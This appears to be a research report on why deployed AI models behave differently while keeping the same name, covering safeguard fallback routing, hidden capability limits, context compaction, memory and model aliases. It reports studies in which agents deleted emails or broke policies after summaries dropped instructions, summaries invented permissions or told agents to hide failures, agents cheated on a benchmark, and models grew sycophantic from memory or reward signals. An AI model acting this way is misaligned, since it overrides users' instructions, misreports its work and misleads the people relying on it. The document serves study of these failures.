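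A tester could also leave out the blocked tasks or count them as failures. For the same two values of *f*, leaving them out gives 80 both times, while counting them as failures gives 76 and 32. Each method is reasonable for a different purpose. Leaving tasks out measures only the requested model's own work, but rival models must then be scored on the same reduced set. Using a substitute shows what a customer with fallback would get, and counting failures shows what a customer without it would get.

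Fable 5's results in independent tests depended on how testers handled the questions it refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, it ranked highest on the questions it answered itself and at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the rest. It dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

How blocked requests are handled matters most in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of developing software exploits, while Fable 5 with fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran cyber tests with Fable 5 in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to another model, Fable 5 made no progress. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the differences between their results come entirely from the safeguards and the handling of blocked requests.

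The share of requests passed to another model also varies widely between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured it on office work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives the company's figures for the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. The table compares these with Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.

| Test or traffic | Share involving a substitute | Source |
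|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, office work | 2% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Ordinary use, early data | under 5% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index | about 8% of tasks | The Decoder |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks | The Decoder |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of attempts | Anthropic |

Sessions, tasks and attempts are different units, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, Anthropic's figure for ordinary use would be a poor estimate of *f* for a test with many science questions or command-line tasks.

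The Terminal-Bench result shows why A and B must come from the right tasks rather than from overall scores. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% overall and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. With *f* = 20.9%, the formula gives 86.9% from these scores, but Fable 5 actually scored 84.3%. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's 88% on the attempts it completed alone, it and Opus together scored only about 70% on the other attempts.

The attempts that fell back to Opus were probably not a random sample, because a cybersecurity classifier flags particular kinds of task, and these may be harder than average for Opus. Opus also took over partway through, which could be harder than starting afresh. Some of the gap may be chance, since the Mythos and Opus scores each come from 445 attempts at 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference to the score on that benchmark.

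Anthropic did not report a separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding a program from its compiled version, because its cyber classifiers block that kind of work. If the blocked requests had fallen back to Opus, the score would have mostly measured Opus's performance.

Reporting *f* is simple when the software logs it. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its index in September 2026, four points above Fable 5, and disclosed that substitutes had produced about 4% of the output tokens. Fable 5.1 could fall back to Opus 5 as well as Opus 4.8, but a stronger substitute is unlikely to explain much of the gain when substitutes produced so few of the tokens. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned students about their programs. The examiner used its fallback model on 3 of 2,192 calls, so the fallback can have affected at most three of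 the 546 sittings.

### The hidden limits of June 2026

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that did not fall back to another model or tell the user. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small set of additional trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

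The small percentage could still represent a large share of requests from the organisations concerned. If each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected around 30% or more of their requests. The share would be lower if they sent more than average, as AI developers probably do.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose powerful models might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared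 that medical researchers would lose help with the AI part of their projects.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies.

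Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did.

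This dealt with the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered it legitimate but called the original approach a serious mistake.

The secrecy would also have made the model harder to measure. With visible fallback, a tester can count the affected tasks and separate A from B. Under the hidden limits, *f* was unknown, B was the score of a deliberately weakened Fable 5, and every reply came back under Fable 5's name. Someone testing its skill at AI engineering could have reported a score lowered by the safeguard as the model's actual ability. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, but that would not have helped a tester identify the affected answers.

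### Changes to the classifiers after release

Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cyber classifier when the model returned on 1 July after a suspension. The new classifier blocks a behaviour that the earlier one missed, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A team that ran the same coding test in June and July could have seen a lower score or more refusals in July, even though the weights had not changed.

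The second change, by contrast, loosened restrictions. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards had blocked almost all biology questions. By 7 August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Opus 5 had also replaced Opus 4.8 as the substitute model by that date.

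Suppose a medical test had sent 40% of its questions to the substitute in June. An 85% reduction would bring that to 6%. If the main model scored 80 and the substitute 60 both before and after the change, the overall score would rise from 72 to 78.8, an apparent improvement of almost seven points. In June, the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets might well have gone to Opus 4.8. After the update, Fable 5 was more likely to answer it, because Anthropic had specifically tried to let everyday health questions through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

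Opus 5.5 now has similar biology classifiers and one for frontier AI development, all of which send requests to Opus 5. This makes it harder to compare the two models in those subjects, because some answers credited to Opus 5.5 may come from Opus 5.

### Routing at OpenAI

OpenAI had already introduced a form of fallback for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, but acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

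The checks initially applied to accounts, so tasks in a test may not be independent. A few security tasks early in a run could affect which model handles ordinary programming tasks later, or another test on the same account. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. The API's logs showed which model had responded, but notices within the product appeared first in an early test version of OpenAI's command-line tool and were due in its other products within days.

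For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the procedure and now runs an additional safety check that may delay the response. During the check, the user may get the option of retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. If the user waits, the original model's answer continues once it passes the check. Test results then don't mix answers from different models unless the user picks Luna, but a delay can still lower a score in a timed test. If an account sends many risky requests, the extra checks may temporarily apply to all its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra.

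In 2025, ChatGPT's routers chose a model before any model had refused the request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that the share using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

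About four months later, OpenAI removed this router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source told *Wired* that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning can take minutes, and that the extra computation was expensive. Someone who asked the free version the same hard question before and after the change could have noticed a worse answer and blamed the new model, when the main difference was that the question no longer went to a reasoning model automatically.

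ChatGPT's separate routing of sensitive messages began in September 2025. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT switched to a stricter model for individual messages without notifying the user, so consecutive replies could come from different models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. One user's technical review suggested that the router also redirected harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. The review is weaker evidence than a provider's log, which users could not consult.

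When OpenAI removed the main router from the free and Go plans, it also stopped redirecting conversations that showed signs of distress on those plans. It justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety benchmarks. Those users' protection then depended on how the default model responded instead of on routing them to the right model. These changes were all deliberate, unlike the routing errors that affected some Claude users in 2025.

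## What is lost or added when a system summarises a session or remembers its user?

A model depends on software to resend the earlier messages of a conversation, and it can use something a person mentioned last month only if the software has also stored it. The software usually leaves something out. As a result, a model whose weights have not changed may follow a rule in the morning and break it in the afternoon, or give two people different answers to the same question.

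### How a harness shortens a long session

An agent that works for hours can produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many context windows hold. The harness then replaces the earlier part of the session with a shorter version, which is known as compaction. It starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window and α is a fraction set by the harness. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual fraction at 90–95%. With a window of 400,000 tokens and α at 0.9, compaction would start at 360,000.

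The most common method is self-summarisation, in which the model doing the task writes the summary. OpenCode, the harness that Salle and colleagues used, prompts the model to describe what it has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. The summary should also include important technical decisions and any user requests or constraints that should persist. OpenCode then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

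The system prompt survives word for word, and some harnesses also keep the most recent turns or the files in use. Everything else in the old context, including the user's original request, survives only if the summary covers it. The agent can still open files it saved to disk.

A harness can also delete selected material without asking a model to rewrite anything. In Salle and colleagues' version of clearing old tool results, the harness works backwards through the session, keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The context still shows that the agent opened a file, but no longer includes what the file contained. A harness can also remove the reasoning tokens from earlier turns, as a bug in Claude Code once did. The agent can then still see what it decided, but may no longer have the reason. Harnesses can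 combine these methods with self-summarisation.

### Deleted emails

In February 2026, an alignment director at Meta reported that an agent had begun deleting her emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

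The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 whose summaries had dropped it. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why repeating the instruction did not prevent every deletion.

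Wang and colleagues then measured how often compaction loses such instructions, which they call side constraints because they govern how to do a task without changing its goal. They wrote 15 of them and inserted each into 50 long chats, 50 records of tool use and 50 records of web research. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints.

That average covers very different methods. One kept only the last five turns, so it almost always lost an instruction from the start of the session. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer records, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the type of session. The chat records were also unusually disjointed, because each joined about 128 separate conversations. But performance was also poor on more natural material. No method retained more than 28.6% in a test that used 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, and the coding sessions that followed from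 them.

Retention was higher in shorter sessions, reaching about 90% in some tests at 10,000 tokens. It also tended to be higher when the constraint came near the end of the session, or when the user repeated it or called it important. With one combination of summariser and prompt, calling the constraint important raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%. Restating a rule can therefore make it more likely to survive summarisation, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

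### The model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it

A lost rule does no harm unless the agent later has a chance to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests such cases with nine tasks in which a policy appears early in a session and a later request calls for an action it forbids. In one task, the policy bans emails to addresses outside the company, and the agent later gets a request to send one.

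Chen ran each task three times on seven models. With the policy still in the context, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a policy. Compaction therefore undid almost two-thirds of the policy's effect. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, with 27 runs per model.

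The increase was 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but only six points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A test of well-known safety rules could therefore miss most of the problem.

To check that the missing rule was responsible, rather than the length of the session, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a long session without compaction, and the model never broke the policy. With a summary that omitted the policy, it broke the policy in 60% of runs. When Chen put the policy back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

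In another experiment, Chen had three models write summaries and gave each summary to all three models to act on. The table shows how often the models acting on the summaries broke the policy, with 15 runs for each pairing of summarising model and acting model.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
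| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that violations depend on which model wrote the summary, not on which model acts. The writer clearly has a large effect, since the violation rate, averaged across the acting models, was 9% with GLM's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 60% with DeepSeek's. But the acting model also matters, particularly when the summary has lost the rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the policy in a third of runs and DeepSeek in nearly all. Each run accounts for almost seven percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

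Suppose a tester compares GLM with DeepSeek in the usual way, letting each model summarise its own sessions. GLM breaks the policy 7% of the time and DeepSeek 93%, a gap of 86 points. The gap shrinks to 6 points if both work from GLM's summaries, and to 40 if both work from DeepSeek's. Most of GLM's advantage comes from writing summaries that keep the rule. That ability is still part of GLM's weights, but a product that used a cheaper model to write the summaries would lose it, even if GLM took every action. The tester can separate the effect of writing summaries from the effect of acting on them only by also running each model on the other's summaries.

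When Chen cut the length limit for compaction summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen's main experiment deliberately used tight limits, so its 30% violation rate may not apply to a product that allows longer summaries. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

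### Why task scores can stay flat

Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction also makes agents worse at their work. They ran OpenCode on three demanding benchmarks, in which agents reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program from scratch (ProgramBench) or train a small language model (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

The compaction threshold made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction, so its results provide little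 evidence about whether the threshold matters.

Even so, the summaries dropped rules. ProgramBench forbids agents from copying the original program, using the internet or submitting anything derived from the original. Salle and colleagues counted how many of these three rules remained in each summary.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
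|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | medium | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | max | 0.51 | 0% |

The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Each new summary builds on the last, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to return. Some of the increase may also come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Opus and dropped more rules each time. Opus ran at a higher effort level, so the difference between the models in the table can't be attributed to their weights alone.

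Compaction can lose rules without lowering scores because the two depend on different information. An agent rebuilding a program saves its work to disk and can reopen the files after compaction, but no file contains the ban on internet access. Losing the ban need not lower the score either, since an agent that copies the original program from the internet may well pass more tests. In these runs, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the study is not evidence that lost rules caused it.

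Its evidence that scores hold steady is also limited. The score comparisons cover three papers and two programs, with two runs per task and setting. On PostTrainBench, the results varied too much to support any conclusion.

The study also includes 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, containing 269 user instructions. Summaries kept 81% of these, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The real sessions were more coherent, different models wrote the summaries, and many of the instructions described what to build. Summaries lost only 6.2% of requirements for features, such as a blue button, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch, such as an instruction to leave a folder alone.

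No other compaction method beat self-summarisation, and some did worse with particular models. Removing old reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but not the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, Opus's score changed little, but GPT-5.4's again fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Saving the complete old context to a file the agent could consult did not help either.

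### Instructions that nobody gave

Summaries can also introduce permissions or restrictions that were never in the session. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested this with artificial office and coding tasks, each with a definitive record of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that the record did not support. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because two AI readers had to agree on each case and they read only the summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

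In one case, someone approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent then renamed the folder in two of four runs.

To test whether these false permissions changed what agents did, Chu restarted the agents from the moment of compaction with an edited summary. Agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries, compared with 7 when a neutral sentence replaced the false permission and 25 when a different sentence was replaced. Chu chose to pool these results after seeing them, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. False permissions probably cause some unauthorised actions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

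The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In a test that Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the restriction removed, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). Telling the agents exactly what they were allowed to do cut the number to 43. Many of these restrictions followed a rejected request about the wrong item, and removing the restriction still left the agent without the name of the right item.

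A small change to the system prompt prevented most unsupported restrictions. Chu replaced a vague statement that some actions need approval with a sentence saying that approval is needed only when the rules or the user require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

Chu mainly tested small models. The agents also could not see the user's original request after compaction, which probably gave the summary more influence than it would have in many products. But larger models make such errors too. Chu cites OpenAI's reports on two models in training, in which 2.15% and 0.27% of compaction summaries contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

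### Keeping rules outside the summary

If summaries don't reliably preserve rules, a harness can store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It eliminated violations in all seven models in the main experiment and added only about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context, so pinning did not make them refuse legitimate work. Putting the policy in the system message, which the harness preserved, also worked, but the system message doesn't contain rules that first appear mid-conversation.

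Pinning requires someone or something to recognise the rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message for constraints and add any it found to a list, which the harness then attached to the summary. This retained 90–95% of the constraints. Given a choice between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it, the acting model chose correctly 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%. When the researchers instead rewrote the summary prompt to ask specifically for constraints, retention on the chat records stayed below 40%.

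A list of pinned rules drawn only from user messages misses rules in a policy document that the agent opened. Rules that the user has cancelled also need to be removed, but Chen notes that a model can't reliably tell a real change to a pinned rule from a false one elsewhere in the conversation. Some rules are only implied, so there is no sentence to pin.

A model may still break a rule that its context states correctly, as happened in the 13 inboxes with deletions after a reminder. Chu planted false approvals in summaries and then added a correct statement of the agent's permissions at the end. This reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions only from 53 to 42 of 142, whereas removing the false approval reduced it to one.

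### How memory works

Compaction lets one session continue, whereas memory carries information into later ones. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory usually works. An extraction step picks out short statements from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian". Software stores these statements, and some systems add dates or links between related facts. When the user starts a new conversation, a retrieval step selects the statements that seem relevant, and a formatting step adds them to the prompt.

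System prompts extracted from popular assistants suggest that these products usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation instead of selecting relevant ones (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*). In that case, the model has to work out which ones are relevant.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that ibuprofen can't affect blood pressure because it is sold without a prescription, and the assistant explains why this is wrong. If the extraction step stores only the user's belief, the correction is lost. When the user later asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, the model receives the mistaken belief along with the question. It may then agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy.

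### Answers with and without memory

Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST to test this. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas with widely agreed answers. For each, they generated a conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view. They then asked the question with no earlier context, with the full conversation, or with the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. Their measure is

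sycophancy = P(model picks the user's wrong answer | model was right with no context)

The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

| What the model received | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

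The first row isn't zero because answers vary between runs. Memory added at most a few points on the science and medical questions but made a large difference on the moral dilemmas, where the choice of memory system mattered almost as much as having one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

The researchers attribute most of this to extraction. Mem0 tends to store what the user believed and leave out the assistant's reply, so its sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate dropped to 6.9%. The wording around the memories also had an effect, as presenting the full conversation as a set of memories, rather than with a minimal prompt, raised sycophancy on the dilemmas from 12.6% to 21.4%.

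Replacing Mem0's extracted statements with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced sycophancy on the dilemmas from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. Bensal and colleagues warn that their summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the summaries would probably get worse as a user's history grew. Memory can also correct a model. When the user had been right and the model wrong, Mem0's memories led the model to the right answer on 87% of the dilemmas.

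PersistBench reports much higher failure rates. Pulipaka and colleagues placed between four and 16 memories in the system prompt and asked 18 models questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the 200 sycophancy questions. On another 200, which tested whether memories from one part of the user's life intruded on an unrelated topic, the median failure rate was 53%.

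The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was bad. These figures therefore don't estimate how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. GPT-5.2, the best model on the sycophancy questions, failed 36% of them with one answer and 59% with three.

Two controls are more informative about the effect of memory. When the researchers removed the memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy questions on average, so memory did not cause every failure. However, the AI judge saw the memories in both conditions and may have marked some answers as sycophantic because they happened to match a belief the model had never been shown. In the other control, the researchers kept the same 50 questions but replaced the memories with ones from other examples, and failure rates fell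 from 59–100% to 6–42%.

Turning memory off, or retrieving less of it, withholds useful memories as well as harmful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues required a closer match between a memory and the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions where the memories would have helped rose from 20% to 97%.

### When a memory should count

A memory can be accurate and relevant and still be the wrong basis for an answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates cases in which a model should use a memory, ignore it, limit it to its original purpose or replace it with a newer one. For example, a model should apply a user's preference for short emails to the next email, but not to a report that needs detail.

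The researchers tested seven memory systems with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek answered 74.3% of factual questions correctly without memory, 61.7% with the full earlier conversation and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the memory systems. Most of the drop therefore appeared with the full conversation alone, whereas in MIST the full conversation hardly affected GPT-5.2's science answers. The difference may come from the models or from how the researchers wrote the conversations, but poor extraction can't be the whole explanation for DeepSeek's lower accuracy, because accuracy also fell when nothing had been extracted.

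With Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of the errors in three of the systems happened after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. One system, A-Mem, found both the old and the updated version of a user's preference in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only about 24% of those, so better search would not have fixed the problem. Telling DeepSeek to treat memories cautiously raised its accuracy by 31.6 points when the full conversation contained evidence against a memory, but lowered it by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalisation.

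### Two users of the same snapshot

Agents that write their own notes add another source of variation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, gave 16 models a conversation in which a user pressed a dubious claim, then asked neutral questions in a new session. When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the gap may partly reflect claims they were inclined to accept anyway.

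The same model could behave very differently depending on the software that managed its notes. GLM-5.1 relied on the user's claim in 69.6% of runs in the agent framework Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw, another framework. Newer models generally did better. GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim in 15.2% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 12.7% in OpenClaw, compared with 70.8% and 53.5% for GPT-5.5.

Two people can therefore use the same snapshot on the same day and get different behaviour. One asks about ibuprofen in a new account and gets an answer based on the question alone. The other asks from an account whose memory holds a year of their beliefs about medicines, and the model may defer to those beliefs. Anthropic's classifiers also examine memory, so a stored note could send the second person's question to another model. In a long session, one person's agent may still have the instruction to ask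 before deleting anything, while another's may have lost it in an earlier summary.

Memory also builds up over time. Six months of notes may be the main reason an assistant seems more agreeable in December than in June, though the user may suspect an update. Asking the same question in a fresh session with memory turned off would help to tell these apart. A benchmark that starts every question with an empty history can't detect the effect of accumulated notes.

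## What can change while the model's name stays the same?

A provider can replace the model behind a name without customers changing their code. When it points an alias such as deepseek-chat to a newer snapshot, requests for that name go to different weights. Customers' programs keep working, and they may notice only that the answers have changed.

### Aliases and pinned snapshots

DeepSeek began offering deepseek-chat in May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it also pointed the name deepseek-coder to that model. A researcher who used deepseek-chat for a six-month experiment could have tested three or four models and reported them as one.

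DeepSeek listed these changes in its release notes, but developers had to read the notes to know about them. Google says its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and Anthropic warns that its aliases change over time. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's identifiers have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, yet each one refers to a fixed snapshot.

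Developers who want stability can pin a snapshot, which means naming one fixed version in every request. This keeps the weights, *w*, the same but not the whole configuration, *c*. The provider can still retrain a safety classifier, change the routing or rewrite the software that selects each token. In an app, it can also rewrite the system prompt. The configuration also depends on which company hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not, so Azure may block a question that the same snapshot would answer through OpenAI's API.

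### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's API offered at the same time. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

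A reply in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, soon pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". The reply tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", usually without doing the arithmetic. In one answer, the March version listed the possible factors correctly, then asserted without checking that none of them divided the number.

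After Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to their test, GPT-4's accuracy was 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer gets half of an evenly balanced test right, so the June score fits the newsletter's account. The March score fits less well, because always answering "prime" should also have scored about half. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the newsletter left out composites with factors below 30, such as even numbers, which are the easiest to recognise. The March version may therefore have been better on easy composites, but the original 95-point drop greatly exaggerated the change.

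The programming result had a simpler explanation. Despite being told to supply only the code, the June version had started putting formatting marks around it, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4 passed 70% of the problems in June, compared with 52% in March.

The newsletter used these results to distinguish capability from behaviour. A model has a capability if it can do something under a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular one. A lower score on one prompt is evidence of changed behaviour. To show that the model has lost the capability, a tester also has to try other reasonable prompts and find that none restores the old performance.

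In another test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 if you repeatedly add up the squares of their digits. With an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Nearly all of the loss came from the instruction no longer working, and a different wording might have restored the missing reasoning.

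Formatting could also make the older version look worse. In a question-answering system that searched Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one case, the March version had found the right answer but hadn't formatted it as the surrounding software required, so the system returned an error. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

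The newsletter acknowledged that this distinction is little help to someone whose product has stopped working. A business that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had far more failures in June, even though the code was better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. It had already released five major updates to the model in about a year. The new version was much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

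OpenAI updates such a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In simplified form, the total reward is

R = Σᵢ vᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the score from signal *i* and vᵢ is the importance OpenAI gives it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 0.8 and ratings for 0.2, flattery loses by 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.4). If they count for 0.6 and 0.4, flattery wins by 0.2 (−0.6 + 0.8), and training begins to encourage it.

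These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had similarly weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

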